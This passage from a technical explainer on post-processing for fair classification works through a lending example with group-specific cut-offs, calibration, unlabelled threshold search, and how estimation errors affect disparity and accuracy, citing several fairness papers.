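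The intuition is reasonable for a logistic regression with a dozen features, whose scores are distributed similarly among training cases and new people. It fails for a model that memorises its training data. A lender with a small file and a flexible model can use cross-fitting instead. It divides the file into five parts, scores each part with a model fitted to the other four, and searches for t on all 10,000 scores. Each person's score then comes from a model that wasn't fitted to their outcome, although the final model, fitted to the whole file, will differ slightly from the five used for scoring.

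Some lenders buy their scores from a credit bureau and never see the training data. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) address this setting in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*. They take a finished model as given and correct its decisions using a separate sample, which they call the post-processing set.

### Fitting the outcome probabilities

The model has to return a probability rather than just a decision. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks trained with the log loss can do this. The theorem of Chzhen and colleagues holds for any method whose average absolute error in the probability shrinks to zero as the data set grows. The lender should fit the model without fairness weights or penalties, because the cut-off formula already contains the whole correction.

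The outcome probability ηₐ(x) depends on the group, so the lender can fit one model per group or a single model that has the group as an input. With separate models, group 0's model learns from only 1,000 of the 5,000 training cases. A single model can use what the groups have in common, but it may treat them as more alike than they are. For example, a plain logistic regression with the group as one input assumes that an extra £1,000 of income changes the log-odds of repayment by the same amount in both groups. The lender can try both and keep whichever has the lower log loss in each group among people outside the training part. If the lender may not use the group in its decisions, it fits η(x) without the group and a second model for q(x), the probability of belonging to group 1.

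Lending has a further problem that no later step fixes: a lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approved. If it used to approve only applicants with a repayment probability above 0.5, it has no outcomes for the members of group 0 between 0.34 and 0.5, whom the fair rule would newly approve. The model has to extrapolate to them from stronger applicants. A lender that can afford it may approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject, to collect outcomes in the range where the cut-offs will lie.

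### Calibrating the scores within each group

The rule compares each score with a number such as 0.34, so the scores have to be calibrated. To check this, the lender groups the calibration cases into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its repayment rate.

It has to do this for each group separately. Suppose the model overstates every probability in group 0 by 0.10 and understates every probability in group 1 by 0.025. If group 0 is a quarter the size of group 1, the errors cancel in the average score for all applicants, and checking only that average would not reveal them.

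The standard repairs are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the outcomes with the model's log-odds as the only input, so it estimates just two numbers per group. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the outcomes. It can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it needs more data and gives many people the same score. With 300 calibration cases from group 0, Platt scaling is the safer choice for that group. Both methods preserve the ranking within a group, apart from the ties that isotonic regression creates, so neither can correct a poor ranking.

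The lender should calibrate before searching for t, because calibration can move people across the cut-offs. If the lender recalibrates later, it should repeat the search.

### Estimating the group shares

The group shares can be estimated by counting, so if 8,000 of 10,000 people are in group 1, p₁ = 0.8. The count should cover the people to whom the rule will apply, who may differ from those in the training file. A lender might train on equal numbers from both groups so that the model learns each of them well. If the lender then uses 0.5 for both shares, the formula moves the two cut-offs equally far, and the search ends at 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0.

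Both groups then have an approval rate of 50%, so the disparity is zero. But among the real applicants, four-fifths of whom belong to group 1, parity now adds 1.25 percentage points to the error rate instead of 0.8. Auditing the disparity would not reveal this mistake, because the group shares affect how the correction is divided between the groups, not whether it reaches parity.

### Searching for t without outcomes

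The last quantity to estimate is t. For each value it tries, the lender computes the two cut-offs, finds the share of each group above its cut-off, and subtracts one group's selection rate from the other's. None of these steps uses the outcome Y, so the search can include people whose outcomes the lender does not know.

Lenders have many such people, because a loan may take years to repay, so recent borrowers have no outcome yet, and rejected applicants never will. The lender should also include rejected applicants in the search because demographic parity concerns the selection rate among everyone who applies. If it used only past borrowers, it would balance approval rates in a population that is better qualified than its future applicants. If the lender adds 28,500 unlabelled applications with the usual mix of groups to the 1,500 it set aside, the number of people from group 0 rises from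 300 to 6,000, and the random error in that group's selection rate falls to less than a quarter of what it was.

Chzhen and colleagues showed that unlabelled data are enough even for equal opportunity, which at first seems to need outcomes because it compares approval rates among future repayers. They replace the missing outcomes with the estimated probabilities. In a given group, the share of future repayers who get loans is

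(average of η × decision) / (average of η),

where the decision is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. With a cut-off of 0.34, the lender approves 57.5% of group 0, and these people have an average repayment probability of 0.57. The group's average is 0.4, so the lender approves 0.575 × 0.57 / 0.4 = 82% of the group's future repayers.

Demographic parity is easier to enforce with unlabelled data than equal opportunity, because the selection rate is a count that is correct for the sample even if the model is poor. Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate, and without labels the accuracy of that estimate depends on the fitted probabilities.

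Chzhen and colleagues prove that their method is consistent, meaning that its disparity approaches zero and its error rate approaches that of the best fair rule as both samples grow. They give no convergence rate, because it depends on how fast the chosen model learns the probabilities. In their tests on Adult, a file of census records, a linear logistic regression was 81% accurate, with a gap of 0.12 in approval rates among people with positive outcomes. Their correction lowered the gap to 0.03 and the accuracy to 80%. On COMPAS, a file of criminal defendants, the gap fell from 0.16 to 0.06 and the accuracy from 76% to 74%.

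Later work splits the estimation in the same way. *Set to Be Fair* uses unlabelled data to set its cut-offs for lists of classes. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) first fits an ordinary regression, then adjusts the predictions using a separate unlabelled sample.

### The search in the loan example

To find the t that gives exact parity, the lender starts with the interval from 0 to 0.2 and halves it repeatedly. At each step, the lender raises t if the measured disparity is above the tolerance and lowers it otherwise.

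| Value of t tried | Cut-off for group 1 | Cut-off for group 0 | Disparity | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.563 | 0.250 | −0.141 | Lower t |
| 0.05 | 0.531 | 0.375 | 0.055 | Raise t |
| 0.075 | 0.547 | 0.313 | −0.043 | Lower t |
| 0.0625 | 0.539 | 0.344 | 0.006 | Raise t |
| 0.06875 | 0.543 | 0.328 | −0.019 | Lower t |
| 0.06563 | 0.541 | 0.336 | −0.006 | Lower t |
| 0.06406 | 0.540 | 0.340 | −0.0002 | Lower t |

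After seven trials the lender has the cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.34 to three decimal places. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lender follows the same rule and tries t = 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0375, approaching 0.0384. At t = 0.05 the disparity is 0.055, which is within the tolerance, but the lender still lowers t because a smaller correction adds fewer errors. If the uncorrected model favours group 0, the lender can swap the groups' labels and run the same search.

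The lender can also find t without halving, by ranking the applicants by their bias scores and reversing one decision at a time. An applicant's decision changes when t reaches one divided by their score. This value is 0.08 for a member of group 1 with a probability of 0.55 and 0.04 for a member of group 0 with a probability of 0.4.

With 300 people from group 0, each new approval among them changes the measured disparity by a third of a percentage point, so the lender gains nothing by finding t to ten decimal places. Jiang and Dobriban warn that estimating cut-offs can be very sensitive to noise, and that in a small sample an attainable set of fairness limits can become unattainable. The problem is worse for them than for this lender, because they impose several criteria at once.

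Their method searches for the cut-offs instead of using the formula. For each group, they measure the approval rate among people with positive outcomes and among people with negative outcomes at every possible cut-off on the model's score. They then choose the combination of these rates that has the lowest error within the fairness limits, and find cut-offs that produce it. The rates come from observed decisions and outcomes, so the scores need not be calibrated. But the lender needs outcomes for everyone in the search, so the search can't use the unlabelled applications.

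A finite sample also limits the accuracy any method can reach. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) show that estimating the cut-offs from limited data further reduces accuracy. Their method, FairBayes-DDP+, aims to keep this loss as small as possible.

### Handling tied scores

The search relies on the disparity changing smoothly with t, but decision trees and isotonic regression give many people the same score. Suppose group 0 has only ten distinct scores, 0.04, 0.12, 0.20 and so on up to 0.76, each shared by a tenth of the group, while group 1's scores vary continuously. The lender approves 50% of group 0 if the group's cut-off is just above 0.36, and 60% if it is just below. The cut-off crosses 0.36 at t = 0.056, where group 1's approval rate is 58.1%, so the disparity jumps from 0.081 to −0.019 without passing through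 zero.

The remedies are the same as for any group of people exactly on a cut-off. With a tolerance of at least 0.02, the lender can use the lower cut-off. For exact parity, it can approve 81% of the people at 0.36, chosen by lottery. Jiang and Dobriban get the same effect by having each group's rule choose at random between two or more cut-offs with fixed probabilities. They pick the mixture that changes the fewest of the original model's decisions on average.

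Another way is to add a little noise to the scores before the search. Chzhen and colleagues suggest making the noise smaller as the samples grow, so that it does not affect the result in the long run. The noise should also be much smaller than the gaps between distinct scores. The lender should generate it once per application and keep it, because otherwise an applicant rejected in the morning could resubmit the same form in the afternoon and get a loan.

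### Measuring the result on untouched people

The lender chose t to bring the disparity in the search sample within the tolerance, so a small disparity there doesn't show that the rule works for anyone else. For the first independent test, the lender applies the finished rule to the 2,000 people it set aside at the start. It records the selection rate in each group, the disparity, the error rate in each group, and the error rate of the same model with a cut-off of 0.5. Comparing the error rates of the two rules shows how much accuracy the correction lost.

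If the disparity is too large, the lender may want to raise t a little and measure again on the same people. That would make them a second search sample, and the lender would need new people to check whether the change worked.

### Comparing the three routes

The lender could instead have applied the weights during training, either by counting some errors more than others or by resampling the data. With unlimited data and a flexible model, all three methods lead to the same decisions, so the choice depends on practical matters.

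| | Separate cut-offs | Weighted training | Resampled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fits for one tolerance | One | One for each t tried | One for each t tried |
| Access needed | The model's scores | Software that accepts weights | The training file |
| Calibrated probabilities | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Group-blind version | Needs a second model, for q(x) | Needs only recorded groups in training | Needs only recorded groups in training |

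Separate cut-offs take less computation than weighting or resampling, which requires fitting ten models for ten halvings and about ten more for each new tolerance. Zeng and colleagues reduce this computation by adjusting t during a single training run. They train a network without any correction for the first quarter of the run, then update t at 15 evenly spaced points in the rest.

If the lender resamples the file from scratch for every value of t, the classifier changes because of the random draw as well as the change in t. Zeng and colleagues therefore keep the previous file and add or remove only the cases needed to reach the new proportions. In their simulations, this made the results less variable and improved the balance between accuracy and disparity.

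Cut-offs also give more control, since the effect of weights can fade in a large network, but weighted training keeps its advantage for simple models whose formula is wrong. *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* (2024) notes that researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing does worse than training with the constraint, but cites Cruz and Hardt (2024), who found that post-processing often did better on real data.

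Legal restrictions may determine the choice of method before these considerations do. Separate cut-offs explicitly use the applicant's group when making the decision, and so does weighted training if the model has the group as an input. Zeng and colleagues caution that both post-processing and changes to the training data may conflict with some data-protection rules.

### Tests by Zeng and colleagues

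Zeng and colleagues tested all three routes, first on artificial data for which they could calculate the best fair classifier exactly. They drew the features from bell curves with the same spread but a different centre for each cell. The log-odds of a positive outcome are then linear in the features, so logistic regression has the right form. They trained on 10,000 cases and tested on 5,000 new ones.

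| Tolerance | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with separate cut-offs | Disparity with separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 72.2% | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 73.6% | 73.6% | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 75.3% | 75.3% | 0.300 |

Weighting and resampling gave the same figures to within 0.1 percentage points. The test confirms that the estimates work when the model is right and the file is fairly large, but it doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

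For that they used the standard Adult, COMPAS and law school datasets. The classifier predicts the same outcomes in Adult and COMPAS as in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and it predicts admission in the law school data. The groups are men and women in Adult, and white and non-white people in the other two. They trained a small neural network with 32 hidden neurons on 70% of each dataset, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated everything with 50 random splits. The entries below are the average disparity among the test cases, with the standard deviation across splits in brackets.

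| File | Tolerance | Resampling | Weighting | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.008 (0.005) | 0.017 (0.020) | 0.006 (0.004) |
| Adult | 0.08 | 0.075 (0.012) | 0.079 (0.011) | 0.082 (0.011) |
| COMPAS | 0 | 0.030 (0.024) | 0.034 (0.027) | 0.030 (0.022) |
| COMPAS | 0.06 | 0.056 (0.029) | 0.087 (0.047) | 0.062 (0.034) |
| COMPAS | 0.12 | 0.111 (0.037) | 0.130 (0.041) | 0.116 (0.037) |
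| Law school | 0 | 0.007 (0.005) | 0.007 (0.005) | 0.004 (0.003) |
| Law school | 0.032 | 0.034 (0.007) | 0.036 (0.007) | 0.032 (0.005) |

On Adult and the law school dataset, the achieved disparity is close to the requested one. On COMPAS, which is much smaller, the average is still close for separate cut-offs and resampling, but individual splits vary widely. With separate cut-offs and a requested disparity of 0.12, the achieved disparity typically fell between about 0.04 and 0.19, and it exceeded the tolerance in nearly half of the splits.

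Random scatter, rather than a systematic failure, explains the averages of 0.030 at exact parity. The test records the size of the disparity without its sign, so overshooting and undershooting cannot cancel. If the disparity among the test cases varied around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.037, as it did around 0.116, its average size would be 0.030 with a standard deviation of 0.022, which match the COMPAS figures for separate cut-offs. The same calculation fits the results for Adult and the law school file.

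Weighting was the least exact method at tight tolerances. On COMPAS, its average disparity was 0.087 when the requested level was 0.06. On Adult, when exact parity was requested, its disparity was nearly three times that of separate cut-offs.

Zeng and colleagues compared their methods with six earlier ones by plotting accuracy against disparity. Their resampling had the best balance of accuracy and disparity among the methods that change the training data. One earlier method, which aligns the groups' distributions before training, kept good accuracy but could not reach parity. Another, which creates artificial positive cases for the disadvantaged group, lost more accuracy than resampling at every level of disparity. Their weighting did better than two earlier training methods on COMPAS and about as well on the other datasets. One of those two methods lost accuracy suddenly as the disparity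 neared zero. The other, which trains the classifier against an adversary that predicts the group from the classifier's output, never came close to parity.

Among the methods that correct a finished model, the plug-in rule performed about as well as the bias scores of Chen and colleagues and the optimal transport method of Xian and colleagues. This is unsurprising, because all three estimate the same best classifier. The results therefore support the shared approach more strongly than they support any one method. They come from small networks and three familiar benchmark datasets, so they are weak evidence about large models.

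### Misprints in the preprint

The numbers above come from the February 2024 preprint, and several of its formulas would mislead a programmer. One formula for the cut-offs is missing a 2, as noted earlier, and the others concern the search for t.

| Preprint | Correct version | Effect in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| The corollary shifts the cut-offs by t/pₐ | Shift by t/(2pₐ) | At t = 0.064 the disparity is −0.25 instead of zero |
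| The corollary's condition on t adds the two selection rates | Subtract one rate from the other | The sum never falls below 0.72, so no t satisfies a smaller tolerance |
| The next t is half the difference between the ends of the interval | Take half their sum | Between 0.05 and 0.1, the search tries 0.025 instead of 0.075 |
| A disparity above the tolerance lowers the upper end | Raise the lower end | The search moves away from 0.064 |
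| The estimate divides each group's selection rate by its share | Subtract the plain rates | A disparity of 0.25 becomes −1.09 |

The printed search starts with the interval from 0 to 1. If a programmer corrects the midpoint but not the direction, t in the loan example climbs towards 1, where the lender approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. If the programmer corrects neither, t settles near 1/3 and the interval never becomes short enough for the program to stop.

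The disparity estimate seems to apply the group shares twice. The weights 1/p₁ and −1/p₀ give the disparity when the lender averages over all applicants, but the preprint applies them to averages taken within each group. In the unconstrained loan example, the estimate is 0.625/0.8 − 0.375/0.2 = −1.09, but a difference between two proportions cannot be below −1. Searching for the t that makes this estimate zero would give t of about −0.066 and approve 68% of group 1 and 17% of group 0, doubling the original disparity.

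The descriptions of the tests also contain smaller errors. The probabilities of the four cells in the simulation are 0.49, 0.3, 0.12 and 0.18, which sum to 1.09. Replacing 0.3 with 0.21 would bring the total to 1 and make group 1 70% of the population, with a positive rate of 70%, so 0.21 is probably the intended value. The headings for the law school results give three of the tolerances as 0.0016, 0.48 and 0.64, but the achieved disparities of about 0.016, 0.048 and 0.063 imply that the decimal points are misplaced.

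The requested and achieved disparities match closely, which suggests that the program used for the tests did not contain these errors. The journal version, published in 2026, links to the code, and anyone implementing the method should check the formulas against both.

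## How errors in the estimated probabilities change the result

Even a program with correct formulas works from estimates. The model may score one group too low, or the lender may take the group shares from the wrong file. Such errors are systematic, so a larger sample of the same kind would repeat them, whereas random error shrinks as the sample grows.

The harm from a systematic error depends largely on how the lender sets t. A fixed plug-in keeps a value of t that was computed once, perhaps one that came from a supplier or an earlier version of the model. A re-searched plug-in searches again for the t at which the disparity, estimated from the lender's current scores, equals the permitted level.

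### How far an error moves a selection rate

Let gₐ be the density of outcome probabilities in group a at its cut-off, meaning the share of the group per unit of probability. In the loan example, both groups have a density of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so any interval of width 0.01 contains 1.25% of the group. If the lender sets the cut-off 0.01 too high, it wrongly rejects that 1.25%. If the cut-off is right but the scores are 0.01 too low, it rejects the same people. Both errors therefore fit into one number, the shift uₐ, which is the true outcome probability at which the lender divides the group minus the probability at which it should. To a first approximation,

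change in group a's selection rate = −gₐ · uₐ,

and the disparity changes by g₀u₀ − g₁u₁.

If the error in the scores varies from person to person, only its average among people near the cut-off matters at this level of approximation. Scoring someone 0.9 instead of 0.8 doesn't change their decision if the cut-off is below both. The rule is exact in the loan example because the probabilities are evenly spread. In other cases it is accurate as long as their density hardly changes across the shift.

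Errors in the estimated probabilities change a group's approval rate more when many of its members have probabilities near the cut-off. When group 0's probabilities are concentrated between 0.3 and 0.5, the density is 5, and scores that are 0.05 too low cut the group's approval rate from 59% to 34%. With the original spread, the same error lowers the rate by 6.25 percentage points.

A small error ε in t moves group 1's cut-off by ε/(2p₁) and group 0's by ε/(2p₀). In their paper on FairBayes-DDP+, Zeng and colleagues use the share of people between the old and new cut-offs to describe how difficult the problem is. In the loan example that share is about 3.9ε, so an error of 0.01 in t changes the disparity by about 0.039, and four-fifths of that change comes from group 0.

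Crowding probably also explains an odd result in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), which applied group cut-offs from Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, to models in eight evaluations. For a model that predicted which farm businesses would default on loans, the correction raised the disparity between types of business from only 0.009 to 0.031. Fairlearn chose the cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on defaulters and on repayers, so the share of businesses flagged rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. Many more businesses therefore had scores near the new cut-offs, where the same score errors produce a larger gap.

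### Two errors in the loan example

Suppose the lender's scores are correct, but it estimates the group shares from a file where group 0 makes up 25% of people instead of 20%. It then divides t by the wrong shares and gets cut-offs of 1/2 + t/1.5 and 1/2 − t/0.5.

Suppose instead that the shares are correct, but the model's scores for group 0 are all 0.05 too low. A cut-off of 0.34 on the score then admits only people whose true probability is above 0.39.

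| | No errors | Wrong share, fixed t | Wrong share, new search | Low scores, fixed t | Low scores, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, t | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.08 |
| True probability at group 1's cut-off | 0.54 | 0.543 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| True probability at group 0's cut-off | 0.34 | 0.372 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Group 1 approved | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.25% | 57.5% | 56.25% |
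| Group 0 approved | 57.5% | 53.5% | 56.25% | 51.25% | 56.25% |
| Disparity | 0 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Added error, in percentage points | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.8125 | 0.46 | 0.8125 |

The first-order rule predicts both disparities. With the wrong share, the cut-off shifts by 0.0027 in group 1 and 0.032 in group 0, so the predicted disparity is 1.25 × (0.032 − 0.0027) = 0.037. With the low scores, only group 0's cut-off shifts, and the predicted disparity is 1.25 × 0.05 = 0.0625.

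In both cases, the lender can restore parity by searching for t again, without finding out what went wrong. It raises t until it approves equal shares of the two groups, and it can count approvals correctly however bad the scores are. The extra error rises from 0.8 to 0.8125 points, or about one more mistake per 8,000 applicants. Both searches end with true cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.35, although t differs and, in the second case, the lender's cut-off on group 0's score is 0.30.

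Parity therefore requires correct selection rates, measured on people like those the rule will apply to. Accuracy depends more on the scores, which must be calibrated, so that each cut-off falls at the intended probability, and must rank people well, so that those above the cut-off are more likely to repay than those below it.

### Why the accuracy loss is so small

Both fixed plug-ins have lower error rates (29.34% and 29.21%) than the best rule under parity (29.55%) because they close only part of the parity gap. A lender that compared error rates alone would prefer the plug-ins, even though they violate parity.

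Zeng and colleagues avoid this trap with a measure that they call fairness-aware excess risk. When the fairness limit forces the lender to change its decisions, the measure equals

(error rate of the rule − error rate of the best fair rule) + t · (D − δ),

where t is the correct adjustment, so it charges the rule for any disparity beyond the tolerance. The fixed plug-in with low scores has an error rate 0.3375 points below the best fair rule's. Its disparity of 0.0625, priced at 0.064, costs 0.4 points, so its excess risk is 0.0625 points. The re-searched version has no disparity to pay for, and its excess risk is just the 0.0125 points of additional error.

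Once disparity has a price, a wrong decision about an applicant costs twice the distance between that applicant's outcome probability and the correct cut-off. The lender wrongly decides the applicants between the correct cut-off and the shifted one. They make up a share pₐgₐuₐ of all applicants, if we ignore the sign of the shift, and their average distance from the correct cut-off is uₐ/2. Multiplying the share by twice the average distance gives

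excess risk ≈ p₁g₁u₁² + p₀g₀u₀².

In the loan example the loss is u₁² + 0.25u₀², which is 0.0125 percentage points when both shifts are 0.01. The loss is second order, so it grows with the square of the error, and halving the shifts would quarter it. This is because small errors change decisions only for people close to a correct cut-off, for whom approval and rejection are almost equally good.

Zeng and colleagues prove a more general version for their own estimator. Apart from a sampling term, the bound on its excess risk grows as the error in the scores raised to the power γ + 1, where γ is a number such that the share of people within a distance ε of the cut-offs is at most a constant times ε to the power γ. With evenly spread probabilities, γ is 1 and the loss is quadratic. If γ is larger, fewer people are near the cut-offs and small errors matter even less. If a block of people is exactly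 at the cut-off, γ is zero and the loss can be proportional to the error.

The excess loss grows with the square of the error, so it is small only while the error is small. The lender that assumed both shares were 50% ended with cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4, a shift of 0.06 in each group. The formula gives an excess loss of 0.45 points, the difference between the 1.25 points of accuracy that lender lost to parity and the 0.8 points it should have lost.

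### Errors that the search repairs and errors that it hides

Let e₁ and e₀ be the amounts by which the scores are too low in each group. The true probabilities at the two cut-offs are then T₁ = 1/2 + t/(2p₁) + e₁ and T₀ = 1/2 − t/(2p₀) + e₀. Weighting them by the group shares makes t cancel:

p₁T₁ + p₀T₀ = 1/2 + p₁e₁ + p₀e₀.

The best rule's thresholds have a weighted average of exactly 1/2. Changing t can therefore compensate for any difference between the groups' errors, but not for the weighted average of those errors.

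The weighted average of the errors can be zero even when both groups' scores are wrong. For example, one model overstates every probability in group 0 by 0.10 and understates every probability in group 1 by 0.025. Keeping t fixed at 0.064 would produce a disparity of −0.156, in favour of group 0. Searching for t again gives t = 0.024, which puts the cut-offs on the scores at 0.44 for group 0 and 0.515 for group 1. The true probabilities at those cut-offs are 0.34 and 0.54, which are the cut-offs of the best rule.

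The opposite happens when the scores are 0.05 too low in both groups. A fixed t still gives parity, since both groups' approval rates fall by the same 6.25 points, and a new search changes nothing. But the cut-offs on the true probabilities are now 0.59 and 0.39, and the added error is 1.11 points instead of 0.8. Checking the disparity would not reveal this mistake, but checking calibration within each group would. Recalibrating the scores within each group also removes the smaller loss that remained after the search when only group 0's scores were too low. When the share was wrong, the scores were already calibrated, so the lender has to correct the share instead.

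Over-confident scores can be harmless if t is searched for again. Suppose the model exaggerates every probability's distance from 1/2 by half, in both groups and for everyone the lender will score, so that a true probability of 0.4 becomes 0.35. If t stays fixed, the disparity is 0.083. A new search finds t = 0.096. The formula keeps the two cut-offs' distances from 1/2 in the correct ratio at any scale, so the cut-offs in terms of true probabilities are again 0.54 and 0.34.

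### Errors that put people in the wrong order

Neither changing t nor ordinary calibration can correct errors in how the model ranks applicants. Suppose half of group 0 is self-employed, with the same spread of repayment probabilities as the other half. The model scores the self-employed members 0.1 too low and the others 0.1 too high. With a cut-off of 0.34 on the score, a self-employed applicant needs a true probability of 0.44 to be approved, while the others need only 0.24. The lender approves 45% of the self-employed members and 70% of the others. The average is the correct 57.5%, so parity holds exactly.

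The added error rises from 0.8 to 1.05 points. A self-employed applicant with a 0.43 chance of repaying is rejected, while a salaried one with a 0.25 chance gets a loan. The usual calibration check for group 0 would detect the errors only at the two ends of the range, because at other scores the errors for self-employed and salaried applicants cancel. To find them, the lender has to suspect that employment status matters and check calibration separately among the self-employed.

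In a worse kind of misordering, a higher score goes with a lower probability. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, point out that a score can be calibrated for the whole population and still have this fault within one demographic group. Applying a cut-off then excludes qualified members of the group in favour of less qualified ones. Their remedy makes the smallest change to a calibrated classifier that ensures higher scores mean higher probabilities in every group. On US census survey data, this often made the scores only slightly coarser and the shortlists only slightly longer.

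### A search on scores that fit the training data too well

The exaggerated scores were harmless because they were distorted in the same way for the people in the search as for the people who applied later. If the search uses the model's own training cases, the distortion is no longer the same.

For example, suppose the model gives new people their true probabilities but scores each training case as the average of the true probability and the recorded outcome. A repayer with a true probability of 0.4 then scores 0.7, and a defaulter with the same probability scores 0.2. Among the training cases, a cut-off of 0.5 approves exactly the people who repaid, so the disparity is 0.20. Raising t from zero to 0.04 changes no decisions, because no training case has a score between the old and new cut-offs. The search reaches parity at t = 0.12, with cut-offs of 0.575 and 0.2.

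New applicants have no such gap in their scores. The same cut-offs approve 53% of group 1 and 75% of group 0, a disparity of −0.22. This is almost as large as the original gap, but in the other direction, and the cut-offs add 2.8 points of error instead of 0.8. The model's estimated probabilities were correct for these applicants, and a search on people outside the training file would have found 0.064.

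Narla observed this failure under demographic parity. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted maths results for 395 students and fitted its training records perfectly. Choosing the cut-offs on those records raised the disparity between the sexes from 0.235 to 0.363. Choosing them on a quarter of the training records, held back from the model, lowered it to 0.007. On 15,830 records from a US medical survey, the first method raised the same model's disparity by race from 0.089 to 0.253, and the second lowered it from 0.086 to 0.037. The 0.007 may be partly luck because the student dataset is so small, but each method moved the disparity in the same direction on both datasets.

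Logistic regression and gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, do not memorise so thoroughly by default. In all four comparisons with these models, holding records back improved disparity less than using the training records did. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents another fairness toolkit, reports that decision trees, random forests and the boosting program XGBoost all reached zero training error on standard datasets with their default settings. A Fairlearn method that imposes fairness during training then failed to enforce it. *OxonFair* therefore selects cut-offs on validation data not used in training.

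### Tied scores

The first-order rule fails when many people share a score, because the density there is infinite. Suppose that isotonic regression gives a tenth of group 0 the score 0.345, just above the cut-off of 0.34. If the scores were 0.01 lower, these people would all fall below the cut-off and the group's approval rate would drop by ten percentage points. With evenly spread scores, it would take an error of 0.08 to cause the same drop.

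A new search can't fully compensate, because the disparity jumps over zero. The lottery that would close the remaining gap is easy to get wrong when the ties are in the true probabilities and the model only estimates them. People who all have a probability of 0.36 then get scores scattered a little above and below it, and a plain cut-off divides them by accidents of estimation. The FairBayes-DDP+ method treats everyone whose score is within a small distance of the cut-off as tied. In group 0, it approves each of them with probability

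(group 1's approval rate above its band − group 0's approval rate above its band − δ) / (share of group 0 in the band),

limited to the range from zero to one. The same method looks for jumps in the disparity when it estimates t, because a jump reveals the right value of t more precisely than a gentle slope does.

In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) prove that the other remedy, adding noise to the scores, preserves fairness and raises the error by at most the size of the noise when there are two classes. In their experiments, the noise was about a ten-thousandth of the typical score.

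### Bounds that hold for any error

The errors in the worked examples all have a simple form, but Xian and Zhao prove bounds that hold for any error in the scores. If the lender knows everyone's group and searches again for the best fair rule using the wrong scores, the rule it finds still satisfies the fairness limit exactly. Its error rate exceeds that of the true best fair rule by at most twice the average absolute error in the scores.

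For two classes, the proof compares the rule the lender finds, f̂, with the best fair rule, f*. Both meet the fairness limit, which depends only on groups and decisions, so the lender could have chosen f*. It chose f̂ because f̂ has the lower error rate according to the estimated scores η̂. The true error rate of f̂ can therefore exceed that of f* only through applicants whom the two rules treat differently, and each of them adds at most 2|η̂ − η| to the difference.

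For the scores that were 0.05 too low in group 0, the bound is 2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.02, or two percentage points, and the actual loss was 0.0125 points. For the self-employed applicants, the bound is four points and the loss was 0.25 points. The bound is so loose because it must also hold when everyone is near a cut-off. If half of all applicants had a probability of 0.51 and half had 0.49, and the model swapped the two, every decision would be reversed and the error would rise by two points, half of the four that the bound allows.

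Errors in predicted group membership are more serious because they can break parity. With such errors, the bound on the extra error also grows as the tolerance shrinks. Xian and Zhao show that calibrating the group predictions removes the excess disparity, even if the predictions stay imprecise. For this, the predictions have to be right on average among people with the same outcome score and predicted group probabilities.

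Their tests only partly support this. They compared calibrated and uncalibrated models on census, criminal justice and biography data, without using group membership to make decisions. In many cases calibration made classifiers fairer, more accurate, or both, but the improvement was not consistent across datasets, models and criteria.

Under other criteria, errors in the outcome scores can also break the fairness requirement. Predictive parity requires the repayment rate among approved applicants to be the same in every group, and likewise the rate among rejected applicants, so the lender needs correct probabilities to know whether it complies. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) proves that the gap between groups in each rate is at most twice the largest calibration error. Scores off by up to 0.05 could therefore leave a gap of 0.10 that is undetectable from those scores. The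 gaps in the paper's experiments were considerably smaller than the bound.

### Whether correcting an imperfect score is good enough

The bounds compare the lender's classifier with a rule based on the true probabilities, which are unknown. To choose a method, the lender instead needs to know whether training with the fairness requirement would produce a better classifier than correcting an ordinary one afterwards.

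*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) argues that a rule based on the features can be far more accurate than a correction applied to a trained model's predictions. Its criterion is equalized odds, which requires the groups to have equal selection rates among people with the same outcome. In its example, half of the people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome for, say, 95% of people, and a single feature matches it for 90%. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is the group, so an ordinary model ignores the feature. A correction that uses only this prediction and the group cannot distinguish between members of the same group, so to satisfy equalized odds it has to treat everyone alike, and it is wrong half the time. A rule that follows the feature satisfies equalized odds exactly and is wrong for only 10% of people.

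The model in this example discarded information that the correction needed. Woodworth and colleagues accept that the failure disappears if an unrestricted model learns probabilities, for instance by minimising squared error, but it returns if the model is restricted. A linear model that may use only one input again uses the group, and the corrected rule has a squared error of 0.25, while a fair model of the same kind could reach 0.09. They conclude that fairness generally has to be part of the training.

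The example is much weaker under demographic parity. A rule that follows the feature would select 86% of one group and 14% of the other, which violates parity. Even with the true probabilities, the best rule under parity is wrong for 45.6% of people, compared with 50% for the corrected prediction. The underlying warning still applies, because a lender in the loan example that kept only the unconstrained decisions would have to close the gap by lottery, losing 2.5 points of accuracy instead of 0.8.

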